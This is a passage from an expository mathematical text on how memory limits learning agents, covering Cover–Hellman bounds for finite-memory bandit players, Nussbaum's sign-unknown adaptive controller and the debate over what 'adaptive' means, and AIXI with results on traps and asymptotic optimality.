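Cover and Hellman objected that the earlier papers tried one design after another without finding the best automaton for a given m. They found it with the help of a simpler problem. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, consider a machine that watches flips of a single coin and guesses, after each flip, which of two known biases the coin has. With unlimited memory the probability of a wrong guess goes to zero. With m states, the lowest long-run probability of error is

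P* = [2(π₀π₁γ^(m−1))^(1/2) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the prior probabilities of the two biases, and γ measures how much a single flip can reveal. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 under the first bias and 0.4 under the second, heads favours the first bias by a factor of 1.5 and tails favours it by a factor of 2/3. Dividing the larger factor by the smaller gives γ = 2.25. With equal priors the formula simplifies to 1/(γ^((m−1)/2) + 1). For ten states this is 1/(1.5⁹ + 1), or about 0.025. The formula holds when γ^(m−1) is at least as large as both π₀/π₁ and π₁/π₀. Otherwise the memory is too small to outweigh the prior, and the machine should always guess the likelier bias.

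The proof bounds how differently the machine can divide its time among its states under the two biases. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time the machine spends there with the 0.6 coin divided by the share with the 0.4 coin. If the states are lined up in order of this ratio and the line is cut between two neighbours, the machine crosses the cut equally often in both directions in the long run, whichever coin is used. A single flip can make an upward crossing at most 1.5 times as likely with the 0.6 coin as with the 0.4 coin, and a downward crossing at least 2/3 times as likely. The crossing rates can therefore balance only if the ratios next to the cut differ by a factor of at most γ = 2.25. There are m − 1 such cuts, so the highest ratio is at most γ^(m−1) times the lowest. For a machine to err with probability e under both biases, the highest ratio must be at least ((1 − e)/e)²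 times the lowest, and solving for e gives the simplified formula.

In the bandit version, the player knows the two win rates but not which arm has which. Cover and Hellman prove that the better arm's long-run share of pulls is at most

l^(m−1) / (l^(m−1) + 1)

where l is the largest factor by which the result of one pull can favour one arrangement of the arms over the other. For rates 0.6 and 0.4, l is 1.5. With two states the limit is 60%, so no two-state player can beat Robbins's rule here. With more states, Tsetlin's design falls well short of the limit.

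| Memory states | Worse arm's share, Tsetlin | Lowest possible share | Regret per 1,000 rounds, Tsetlin | Lowest possible regret per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 30.8% | 22.9% | 62 | 46 |
| 10 | 11.6% | 2.5% | 23 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.05% | 3.4 | 0.09 |

Cover and Hellman's automaton can get arbitrarily close to the limit. Its states form a row. It moves one step towards the first end when arm 1 wins, moves one step towards the other end when arm 2 wins, and ignores all losses. In the inner states it picks an arm by a fair coin flip. At each end it pulls that end's arm, except that with a tiny probability δ it pulls the other. The player can leave an end only by trying the other arm and winning, so it stays there for a long time. Making δ smaller improves the long-run share, but a player at the wrong end then takes longer to leave. δ must stay above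 zero, because otherwise the player stays forever at the end it reaches first. With ten states and a random start in one of the two middle states, this is the wrong end about 14% of the time.

The limit depends heavily on how much one pull can reveal. For rates of 0.501 and 0.5, Cover and Hellman calculate that even a player with 500 states can pull the better arm in only about 73% of rounds. In another of their examples, payoffs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means of +1 and −1. A two-state player can get arbitrarily close to 100% by switching arms only after a payoff below −R, with R large enough. Even with R = 2, the player spends over 99% of its rounds on the better arm, because that arm pays less than −2 with probability 0.00135, compared with 0.159 for the worse arm.

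### How much memory random numbers save

The automaton uses random numbers to choose arms, and in the one-coin problem the best machines also need them to decide when to change state. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.01 or 0.001. A counter that goes up on heads and down on tails stays near the bottom with either coin, so its guesses are hardly better than chance, however many states it has. A machine that uses random numbers to ignore most tails can cancel this drift. With five states, its error can be brought below 1%, by Hellman and Cover's formula.

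*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that there is no upper limit to how much memory randomisation can save. For any m, there are problems in which a two-state randomised machine is almost always right, while every deterministic machine with m states does barely better than a coin flip. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that, for any given problem, a deterministic machine needs at most a fixed number b of extra bits to beat the best randomised one, however much memory both have. The two results are compatible because b depends on the problem and can be as large as we like. Adding b bits also multiplies the number of states by 2ᵇ, which is a large increase if we measure memory in states. Accordingly, *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz,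 2020) finds that the error can fall faster with each added state for randomised machines than for deterministic ones, with no limit on the ratio of the two rates.

A deterministic machine can also waste its states. Counting heads over k flips requires a second counter for the flips, so it takes about k² states. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, report that the error of this method falls at best exponentially in the square root of the number of states. If the machine instead waits for a long unbroken run of heads or tails, its error falls exponentially in the number of states itself. Such a run may take a very long time to appear, but it is much more likely with one coin than with the other, and the machine needs few states to recognise it.

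### Why no fixed number of states is enough

Twenty states can reduce the worse arm's share to 0.05%, but regret still grows in proportion to T. Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, prove that every finite automaton has this problem. The proof is short for the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits. In both, each arm can win or lose, so the automaton can reach the same states in either bandit.

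Suppose first that the automaton can reach a state from which it pulls a single arm forever, whatever rewards it receives. In the bandit where this arm is the worse one, the automaton gets stuck with some probability c > 0 and then loses 0.2 per round, so its expected regret grows at least as fast as 0.2cT.

Now suppose no such state exists. From every state the automaton can reach, some sequence of wins, losses and random choices leads to a pull of the worse arm. The shortest such sequence never visits a state twice, so with m states the pull comes within m rounds. The probability of pulling the worse arm within m rounds is therefore positive from each state, and the smallest of these probabilities, ε, is also positive because there are finitely many states. Every block of m rounds then contains a pull of the worse arm with probability at least ε, so regret grows at least as fast as 0.2εT/m.

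Liu and Halpern's version of the second case allows only two rounds for the player to pull the worse arm. That is too few for an automaton like Tsetlin's, which may need n losses in a row before it changes arms. Allowing m rounds repairs the argument.

The proof fails for a player with infinitely many states because there may be no smallest probability. For example, when the tally player with an unlimited tally is k steps above zero in the 60/40 bandit, its chance of ever pulling arm 2 again is (2/3)^(k+1), which approaches zero as k grows.

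Liu and Halpern proved that for any finite automaton and almost any combination of win rates, some assignment of those rates to the arms makes the automaton's regret grow in proportion to T. So a finite automaton cannot benefit from a small class the way the tally player does.

There are exceptions when one arm always wins or never wins. If one arm always wins and the other wins half the time, Robbins's two-state player stays on the perfect arm once it reaches it, and its regret never exceeds 1. If one of two arms never wins, a player can alternate between them until it sees a win, then stay on the arm that won. In both cases, a single observation can show which arm is better, and the player can remember this with a finite number of states.

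In all other cases, a player needs memory that grows with T for its regret per round to vanish. (One of the theorems about world models proves a related result, that an agent with low regret cannot merge certain histories into one state.) The memory can grow slowly. If a designer knows that the game will last a million rounds and that the bandit is 60/40 or 40/60, a tally limited to 70 values, which fit into 7 bits, keeps regret below 3.2 for either bandit, but regret starts to grow noticeably once the game runs much longer than planned. In a game of the same length with two win-or-lose arms and arbitrary win rates, a player can store the number of pulls and wins of each arm as four numbers of at most 20 bits each, which is enough for a policy of Lai and Robbins's kind.

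A finite automaton is enough if we only require regret to be at most a small fraction of T. Liu and Halpern describe an elimination tournament for K arms, in which the player alternates between two arms until one is M wins ahead, then drops the other and brings in the next. This takes about 2K²M states. With ten arms and M = 50, that is 10,000 states, or 14 bits of memory. They prefer a variant in which the player starts with a high target win rate, compares each arm with it, and lowers it if no arm meets it. In their simulations, this player compares well with *Thompson sampling*, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given everything observed so far. Thompson sampling needs infinitely many states.

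### A player who can read the clock

So far the player's rules have been the same in every round, but a player whose rules may depend on the round number can escape the limit. Cover proved in 1968 that such a player can bring the better arm's share of pulls to one for any pair of coins, using only the round number and the last two results. Cover and Hellman say this takes four memory states, while Berg and colleagues credit Cover with a solution that needs only two.

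The following scheme shows how four states might be enough. One bit stores the player's current favourite arm, and the other stores whether the current test has included a loss. The clock divides the game into testing periods and much longer playing periods. In a testing period, the player pulls arm 1 L times, then arm 2 L times, and repeats this many times. Whenever an arm wins all L pulls of a test, it becomes the favourite. In a playing period, the player pulls the favourite every time.

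With L = 10 in the 60/40 bandit, arm 1 passes its tests about (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as often as arm 2, so the last arm to pass in a testing period is very probably arm 1. The designer increases L in each new testing period, repeats the tests enough times that some arm almost certainly passes, and makes the playing periods so long that the share of all rounds spent on testing shrinks to zero. Regret per round then goes to zero in every two-armed bandit.

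The proof about finite automata does not apply here because the clock does all the counting, which determines which arm the player is testing, how far the test has got and when L goes up. Storing the round number takes 20 bits for a million rounds, so this player uses 22 bits in total, or about four million states. Berg and colleagues point out that any rule that depends on the round number can be made fixed by storing that number in memory, which takes about log₂ n extra bits for n rounds. They count the clock as memory because leaving it out leads to what they call "absurd results", such as a three-state machine that tells two coins apart with arbitrarily small error. They add that the description of a changing update rule may also grow with the number of rounds, and the number of memory states doesn't include this either.

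A policy defined as a function of histories can depend on the round number, because the length of the history gives it. When we measure how much memory the policy needs, we count a clock inside the agent as part of the agent state. An external clock is an observation, so the environment supplies the unlimited number of different readings.

### Environments that the agent sees only in part

In the bandit problems so far, the hidden fact about the environment never changes. Memory can matter even more in partially observable environments where the hidden state changes.

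Suppose a box has two buttons, and only one of them pays at any time. Pressing the paying button drops a coin into a locked drawer and makes the other button the paying one. Pressing the wrong button does nothing. The agent sees the same thing after every press, so a deterministic memoryless policy must press the same button forever and earns at most one coin. A memoryless policy that picks a button at random earns half a coin per press on average. An agent with one bit of memory can alternate between the buttons, so that every press pays except perhaps the first.

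Choosing at random helps here because it keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it cannot replace missing information. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the exit is on the left or the right, each with probability one half. The agent can no longer see the sign when it reaches the junction at the far end. Every memoryless policy, random or not, turns the wrong way half the time. One bit of memory, set at the sign and kept until the junction, is enough to turn correctly every time. With eight equally likely exits, a memoryless policy chooses correctly one time in eight, and the agent needs three bits to choose correctly every time.

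The bits can also be stored outside the agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent actions that set and clear bits in an external memory, and included those bits in its observations. The agent can then follow a memoryless policy and still act on what it saw earlier. A memoryless policy with k external bits behaves like a finite automaton with 2ᵏ states, so it has the same linear regret in bandits. Robbins's two-state rule also counts as memoryless if the latest observation includes which arm the player just pulled. So whether a policy needs memory depends partly on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment.

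Training may fail to find a good way to use the memory, even when there are enough bits. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning In A Simple POMDP*, note that when the policy also controls how the memory changes, training from a random starting point can give poor results. Restricting how the memory can change may improve training, even if it rules out the best policy.

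### Memory when there are many arms

Recent work is mostly about how memory must grow with the number of arms. In *streaming bandits*, the arms arrive one at a time, and the player can store only a few of them at once. To pull an arm it has dropped, the player must wait for the next pass through the stream. Memory here means the number of arms stored, with no limit on the size of each arm's counters.

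Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Memory-Regret Lower Bounds for Streaming Bandits*, prove that with K arms and B passes through the stream, worst-case regret is at least of order

(TB)^α · K^(1−α), where α = 2^B / (2^(B+1) − 1)

This holds for any player whose memory grows more slowly than K. With a single pass, regret is at least of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3), compared with √(KT) for players who can store every arm. For a million rounds and 100 arms, ignoring constants, these are about 46,000 and 10,000. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that stores only a constant number of arms and matches their bound up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, then, a player gains little from storing more arms unless it can store a fixed share of them.

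The number of stored arms matters more when we consider the gaps between the arms' average payoffs. For a single pass, *Tight Gap-Dependent Memory-Regret Trade-Off for Single-Pass Streaming Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives a family of lower bounds for players who store fewer than two thirds of the arms. In one of these bounds, regret on some hard set of bandits is at least of order √(T/m) times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, where m is the number of arms stored and Δ is an arm's gap to the best one. Storing four times as many arms halves this bound. For fixed gaps, the bound grows as √T, which is much faster than the ln T of Lai and Robbins but slower than T. Unlike a finite automaton, a streaming player that stores very few arms can still have regret per round that falls toward zero, because its counters can grow.

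Payoffs can also change from round to round. In *adversarial* bandits, an opponent chooses them, and regret compares the player with the best single arm in hindsight. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) presents an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T and whose memory grows as a power of the logarithms of K and T. An earlier algorithm by Xu and Zhao (2021) needed about √K bits. The 2026 paper also proves that identifying a best arm for future rounds requires memory at least proportional to K.

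Srinivas and co-authors had observed the same difference in 2022 for *expert advice*, a problem in which the player learns after every round what each option would have paid. Peng and Zhang (2023) showed that, in this setting, a player whose memory grows more slowly than the number of options can keep regret growing more slowly than T if the opponent fixes all payoffs in advance, but not if the opponent can react to what the player does. So with many arms, a player may have enough memory for low regret but too little to identify the best arm, and a theorem cannot assume that an agent with low regret can also identify the best arm.

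## A controller that does not know the sign of its own effect

A bandit player needs memory partly because wins and losses are random, so the player learns little from a single result. In one deterministic problem from control theory, every memoryless policy also fails, but a policy that stores one number can succeed.

Engineers call the system they want to control the *plant*. Suppose it has a single measurable quantity x, such as the difference between a motor's speed and its target, which changes at the rate

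x′ = ax + bu

Here u is the controller's action. The number a is positive, so x runs away from zero when u = 0, and b is either +1 or −1. If b = −1, an action meant to reduce x increases it, as if a motor were wired backwards. The controller observes x but not a or b. It *stabilises* a plant if it brings x to zero from any starting value, and we want one controller that stabilises all of these plants.

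A memoryless controller sets u = f(x). To stabilise a plant, it must make x fall whenever x is positive, which requires f(x) < −ax if b = +1 and f(x) > ax if b = −1. No number is both below −ax and above ax, so no memoryless controller stabilises both plants.

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. A linear controller with constant coefficients can store things, such as a running total of past values of x, but it fails however many internal variables it has. The plant and controller together are stable only if their characteristic polynomial, which has the form

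p(s) = (s − a)d(s) − b·n(s)

is positive for every s ≥ 0. The polynomials d and n depend only on the controller. At s = a the first term vanishes and leaves −b·n(a), which cannot be positive for both signs of b.

A clock was enough for the bandit player with four memory states to succeed, but it is not enough for a controller of the form u = g(t)x. The logarithm of |x| changes at the rate a + g(t) for one sign of b and a − g(t) for the other. These rates sum to 2a, so x cannot go to zero in both cases.

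### Nussbaum's controller

In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no controller with a single internal variable could stabilise every plant of this kind, as Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) recount. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). His own controller was more complicated than the versions that followed, according to Ilchmann (1999), in *Switching Functions*. A simple version, which appears in Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, has one internal variable k and two rules:

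k′ = x²

u = k² cos(k) · x

So k rises whenever x is not zero, and it never falls. The controller multiplies x by k² cos k, which is called the *gain*. As k rises, the gain swings between positive and negative values, and the swings get larger.

To see why the sweep stops, multiply the plant's equation by x. This gives xx′ = (a + b k² cos k)x², and the last factor is k′. If k starts at zero and x at x₀, integrating both sides gives

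x² = x₀² + 2ak + 2b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

Time does not appear in this equation, so k alone determines the size of x. The term k² sin k oscillates with growing amplitude and eventually outweighs 2ak in both directions, whichever sign b has. Since x² cannot be negative, k cannot pass the first value at which the right-hand side is zero. k rises towards that value, and x goes to zero.

Here is the whole sweep for a = 1 and x₀ = 1.

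| k | Gain | Size of x if b = +1 | Size of x if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.80 | −7.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | −10.5 | | 6.4 |
| 4.76 | 1.1 | | 7.1 |
| 6 | 34.6 | | 3.0 |
| 6.13 | 37.1 | | 0 |

If b = +1, x shrinks only while the gain is below −1. The gain is positive at first, which makes x grow faster, but it drops below −1 when k reaches about 1.86. From then on x shrinks, and k settles at 2.80.

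If b = −1, the gain has to be above +1. It is positive at first but peaks at 0.55, which is too weak. It then turns negative, and for k between 1.57 and 4.71 the controller drives x away from zero. Once the gain is positive again, it climbs steeply, and x dies out as k approaches 6.13.

The gain has to grow fast enough for this to work. With k cos k in place of k² cos k, the swinging term grows only in proportion to k, as 2ak does, and for a = 2 the right-hand side never reaches zero. Ilchmann's general condition is that, as k increases, the average of the gain over all values from 0 to k must take arbitrarily large positive and arbitrarily large negative values. Functions with this property are now called Nussbaum functions. Another example is k cos √k, which keeps each sign for longer and longer stretches.

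### What the sweep costs

The controller can behave very badly before it succeeds. With a = 1 and b = −1, x reaches about 7 even if it starts at 0.001, because k still has to increase through the whole range where the gain has the wrong sign. Brogliato (1992) calls the behaviour of schemes based on Nussbaum's gain "quite violent" before they settle. When Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of a related type, due to Bengt Mårtensson, on the same plant, x rose from 1 to 300,000.

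Measurement noise causes a different problem, because k adds up squares, so every error raises it. In one of Fu and Barmish's simulations of the k² cos k controller, the sensor reading is off by 0.25 sin 100t. Even if x were zero, these errors would raise k by about 0.03 per unit of time. The gain therefore never settles and eventually changes sign again. Fu and Barmish point out that an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise the system if it persists.

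Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters study disturbances that act on the plant itself and find the same drift in k. The drift leads to "bursting", where x suddenly grows after a quiet period. If k′ = x replaces k′ = x², positive and negative errors can cancel, and they prove that k stays bounded as long as the running total of the disturbance does. In their simulations, even a disturbance of 1000 cos 10t had only a marginal effect on x.

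### A fixed law that engineers call adaptive

Neither of the controller's two rules ever changes. Since k is just the sum of x² over the past, we can also eliminate it. Write N(k) for k² cos k and K(t) for the integral of x² from the start up to time t. Then

u(t) = N(K(t)) · x(t)

This controller is an example of the reduction, because its action is a fixed function of the history of x. Control engineers still call it adaptive, though they have long had trouble defining the term.

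In ordinary language, to adapt is to change one's behaviour to suit new circumstances, but ordinary feedback also responds to circumstances. A thermostat heats more when someone opens a window, and nobody thinks it has adapted. Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark discuss this difficulty in their textbook *Adaptive Control*. They recall that a long discussion at a 1961 symposium ended with the suggestion that an adaptive system is any physical system designed with an adaptive viewpoint. *Correspondence* (1964), a note in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed definitions in which learning is a special form of adaptation. Under those definitions, anyone who wants to say which controllers learn must first settle which ones adapt.

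Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters write that people have asked what an adaptive controller is for as long as the term "adaptive control" has existed. They identify adaptive controllers with nonlinear feedback laws designed for a whole class of systems, whereas classical linear feedback is designed for one system at a time. They openly accept that an adaptive controller is a fixed feedback law and distinguish it by the job it has to do. Their account fits Nussbaum's controller well.

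Suppose instead that we know b = +1 and that a is at most 5. The memoryless law u = −6x gives x′ = (a − 6)x, so for every such a, x shrinks at least as fast as under x′ = −x. This is *robust control*. *Control Theory Tutorial* contrasts robust methods, which respond well across a broad set of possible plants, with adaptive control, in which the system adjusts itself using measurements of the plant's response. The gain of −6 is never adjusted, and Åström and Wittenmark see a consensus that a constant-gain feedback system isn't adaptive.

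### Zadeh's definition

In *On the definition of adaptivity*, Lotfi Zadeh (1963) defined a system as adaptive with respect to a family of situations and a standard of acceptable performance if it meets the standard in every situation in the family. The definition does not refer to the controller's internals.

In the terms used for bandits, this is a competence premise over an environment class, so it gives the same result before and after the reduction. If the standard is that x goes to zero, Nussbaum's controller is adaptive with respect to all plants with positive a and either sign of b. But u = −6x is also adaptive, with respect to the plants with b = +1 and a up to 5.

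With easier families, even systems that nobody would call learners count as adaptive. When a is negative, x goes to zero by itself, so a controller that is switched off is adaptive with respect to all plants with negative a. A family can also have only one member, and then any controller that works on that plant qualifies.

Under Zadeh's definition, a controller is adaptive only relative to a family and a standard, so these verdicts are arguably harmless. The law u = −6x is adaptive with respect to a modest family, but it fails on the family that Nussbaum's controller handles. (Some later definitions of learning are similarly relative to a chosen set of base behaviours.) The interesting claim always seems to be about which family a controller can handle. If so, the word "adaptive" adds nothing once the family and the standard have been stated.

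### Adjustable parameters

Åström and Wittenmark define an adaptive controller pragmatically as one with adjustable parameters and a mechanism for adjusting them. *Towards a Unified Theory of Parameter Adaptive Control* (Morse, 1990) uses a similar division into a process, a controller with a list of parameters, and a "tuner" that adjusts the parameters. This framework covers almost all the continuous-time algorithms that researchers had proposed for stabilising linear process models.

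This classifies controllers the way engineers want. In Nussbaum's controller, k is the parameter and k′ = x² is the tuner. The controller u = −6x has no tuner, so it isn't adaptive.

The problem is that the definition depends on how we write the controller down. The one-line formula for u(t) describes the same behaviour as the two rules, but it is a fixed function of the past with no adjustable parameter. So, unlike with Zadeh's definition, the reduction can change whether a controller meets this one.

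It's also unclear which internal variables count as parameters. Take the plant x′ = x + u + d, where d is an unknown constant push, such as a steady wind. A standard remedy is *integral control*, for example

u = −3x − z, with z′ = x

The variable z settles at exactly d and cancels the push. We could call the controller adaptive by treating z as an adjustable parameter and z′ = x as the mechanism that adjusts it. Engineers usually regard the controller as ordinary linear feedback and z as part of its state, but its behaviour does not determine which description is right.

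### Information acquired along the way

*Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* quotes George Zames, one of the founders of robust control theory, who in 1996 distinguished non-adaptive controllers, which rely only on information available beforehand, from adaptive ones, which also rely on information acquired later. Zames's tutorial, *Adaptive control*, outlines a general theory that links adaptation with identification, the estimation from data of how a plant behaves.

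Taken literally, the definition makes every feedback controller adaptive, because even u = −6x depends on measurements of x. The definition works better if we count only information about which plant is being controlled. The designer chose −6 using a bound already known for a, and no measurement changes that number. Nussbaum's controller starts with the same k for both signs of b and ends with a different k for each.

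It acquires rather little, though. Ilchmann explains that controllers of this type are meant to work without an identification mechanism or probing signals, and no variable in Nussbaum's controller is an estimate of b. The variable k records only the total deviation of x. Once k has settled, an engineer could infer the sign of b, because the final gain must have the opposite sign, but the controller never makes this inference. It sweeps through the gains until x decays to zero.

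Integral control also passes this test, since z ends up equal to the unknown push. A harder case is *gain scheduling*, in which the controller changes its gain with the operating conditions according to a plan made in advance. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* gives flight control and compensation for the speed of a paper machine as examples. An aircraft's current airspeed is information acquired in flight, and it identifies the plant the controller now faces. But the designer has already worked out what to do at each airspeed, and the controller needs no memory if it can measure airspeed directly. The paper concentrates on a narrower kind of adaptive control that combines both ideas, in which a controller of fixed structure automatically adjusts its parameters using acquired information.

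### Where memory becomes necessary

Whether a controller that sees only x must have memory depends on the family of plants, and we can determine this without any of these definitions.

If b = +1 and a is at most 5, a fixed gain is enough. If b = +1 but a can be any positive number, every memoryless controller fails, even though the sign is known. Whatever value f(1) has, there is a plant with a larger than −f(1), and on that plant x can never fall past 1. Ilchmann describes a simple controller for this case:

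u = −kx, with k′ = x²

With k again starting at zero, the same integration as before gives x² = x₀² + 2ak − k². So k stops at a + √(a² + x₀²), which is always more than a. For a = 5 and x₀ = 1 this is about 10.1. The gain grows until it is large enough for whichever plant it faces, and the designer doesn't have to know how large that is.

If b can have either sign, the controller needs memory even when a is known exactly. A theorem that assumes a controller stabilises the plant for either sign of b therefore implies that the controller's actions depend on more than the current x, even if the theorem never mentions adaptation. A theorem that assumes success only for b = +1 and a up to 5 also covers u = −6x, which depends only on the current x.

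The controller still needs memory, but it can work through a finite list of gains instead of sweeping through ever larger ones. Fu and Barmish prove that such a list is enough when the designer knows bounds on the possible plants. For our plants with a up to 5 and b of either sign, the list could be −6 and +6. The controller starts with −6, waits a moment and checks whether x has shrunk enough. If not, it switches to +6. With b = −1 and a wait of 0.1 time units, x grows by a factor of at most e^1.1, or about 3, before the switch, and shrinks afterwards. A small initial deviation therefore stays small, which Nussbaum's controller cannot guarantee.

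This controller has to store which gain it is using and the value x had a moment earlier. When x is small, noise can still cause it to reject a gain that works and run out of gains to try. Fu and Barmish have the controller return to the start of the list when it reaches the end. It may then keep switching forever, but x ends up within a range around zero, and that range is smaller when the noise is smaller.

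## Universal agents and environments with irreversible mistakes

A bandit player who pulls the wrong arm can pull the other one in the next round, and Nussbaum's controller can drive x far from zero and still bring it back. Both can learn by trial and error. When a mistake is permanent, trying things is no longer safe, and there are classes of environments that no policy can learn.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a room that pays 1 per round forever and the other to a room that never pays, and neither room has a way out. The paying room is behind the left door in environment L and behind the right door in environment R.

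The agent chooses before observing anything, so its regret depends only on the probability p that it opens the left door. Over T rounds, its regret is (1 − p)T in L and pT in R. These add up to T, so every policy has regret of at least T/2 in one of the two environments. More memory or computing power doesn't help, because the useful information arrives only after the choice. The similar sum for bandits applied only to players who ignore their history.

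*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses nearly the same example and calls a state like the second room a *trap*. Once an agent is in a trap, its regret must grow in proportion to T. A class of environments with traps can still be learnable. For example, if our agent could spend one round looking through a keyhole, it would lose 1 and then choose correctly every time.

### One function for all computable environments

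In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent meant to learn any environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. AIXI applies Bayes-adaptive planning to this whole class. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter gives each environment e a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K(e)), where K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates e. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

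As with the bandits, averaging over the class gives a single environment, which Hutter calls ξ. AIXI is the best policy for ξ. If the agent lives for m steps, we can find it by working backwards from the last one:

V(h) = max over a of [ sum over o of ξ(o | h, a) · (reward in o + V(h, a, o)) ]

V is zero once the m steps are over, and after each history h AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum.

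AIXI is already defined as a fixed function of the history, so it doesn't need the reduction that turns most learners' update rules into one. It has no training phase and no parameters that change. The probabilities it assigns to environments shift as the history grows, but it always computes them the same way, using Bayes' rule.

No program can compute AIXI exactly, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a program can get close by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a lookup table and repeating one arbitrary action after that. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rewards after step 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a 44-step table would score within 0.01 of AIXI in ξ, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score, the expected discounted reward in ξ, is called *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, so a theorem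 about agents with nearly maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence also applies to the table.

### When the Bayesian policy learns its class

Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as the number of steps T grows. This means that regret divided by T goes to zero, which for bandits is Hannan consistency. No policy is self-optimising for the two-door environments, so none is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, which includes them.

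For smaller classes, Hutter proves a striking result: if any self-optimising policy exists, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too, provided the prior gives every environment some weight. The proof extends the argument that low average regret limits regret in each environment. Let w be the prior weight of environment e. Then

w · (regret of the Bayesian policy in e) ≤ average regret of the Bayesian policy ≤ average regret of the self-optimising policy

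The second step holds because the Bayesian policy has the lowest average regret of all policies. If we divide both sides by T, the right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so the Bayesian policy's regret in e divided by T does too. The argument also works for an infinite list of environments, because we can pick finitely many of them so that the rest together have as little prior weight as we like.

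*Ergodic* Markov decision processes are one class that qualifies. These are environments with a visible state and fixed transition probabilities, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, so they contain no traps. A self-optimising policy can act at random for about T^(2/3) of the T steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for its estimates.

So whether Bayes-optimality implies learning depends on the class. Even when it does, the guarantee allows learning to be very slow, because the bound on regret in e contains a factor of 1/w. With Hutter's weights, this factor is at least about 10³⁰ for an environment that requires a 100-bit program.

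The theorem about average reward also needs a different Bayesian policy for each T. Hutter proves a version for a single policy with discounted rewards, but for ergodic environments the discounting has to flatten over time, so that the agent plans further and further ahead. Weights of 1/k² at step k meet this condition, but weights of 0.9ᵏ don't, because the agent then always plans the same number of steps ahead.

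### Doing well from wherever the agent is

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study criteria that compare a policy with the best policy from the agent's current position, not from the start. The *value* of a policy after history h is the discounted reward it expects from then on, rescaled between 0 and 1. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero along the histories it produces. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the running average of this gap goes to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but they must become rare.

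By these criteria, every policy succeeds in the two-door example, because even in the room that gives no reward, the agent achieves the best possible value, which is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some states are inescapable.

Even so, the criteria are hard to satisfy in the class of all computable environments. For deterministic environments and policies, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount weights are computable.

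For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" always gives 0. Whenever the agent plays down three times in a row, its value at the start of the run is below 0.37, while the best possible value is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop producing such runs after some time T. Now suppose the environment is changed so that, after T, three downs in a row make "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. Always playing down now has a value of about 0.73, but the agent never discovers this and gets at most 0.5.

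The proof depends on the policy being deterministic. A randomized agent could play down in round t with probability t^(−1/3), independently of its other choices, until playing down brings a reward. This probability goes to zero, so the agent's value in the original environment approaches 0.5. But the probability that it plays down three times in a row is about 1/t, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so it is certain to find the hidden reward eventually. If the environment required four downs in a row, this agent might never find the reward.

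*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a policy that works for the whole class, including environments that involve chance, as long as the agent's planning horizon stays bounded. The agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to reveal more about which environment it is in.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any such policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for every other action. The policy always gets 0, though 1 is available in every round. So if a theorem assumes that an agent eventually does well on average in every computable environment, no deterministic program satisfies its premise.

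Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and that the world is not usually so hostile. They are more concerned when the environment is itself a learning agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies worlds with several learners, using Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.

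For some discount weights, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so the agent has to plan about t steps ahead. It may have to explore for that long to get a large reward, but if it keeps doing so, it loses a fixed share of its reward.

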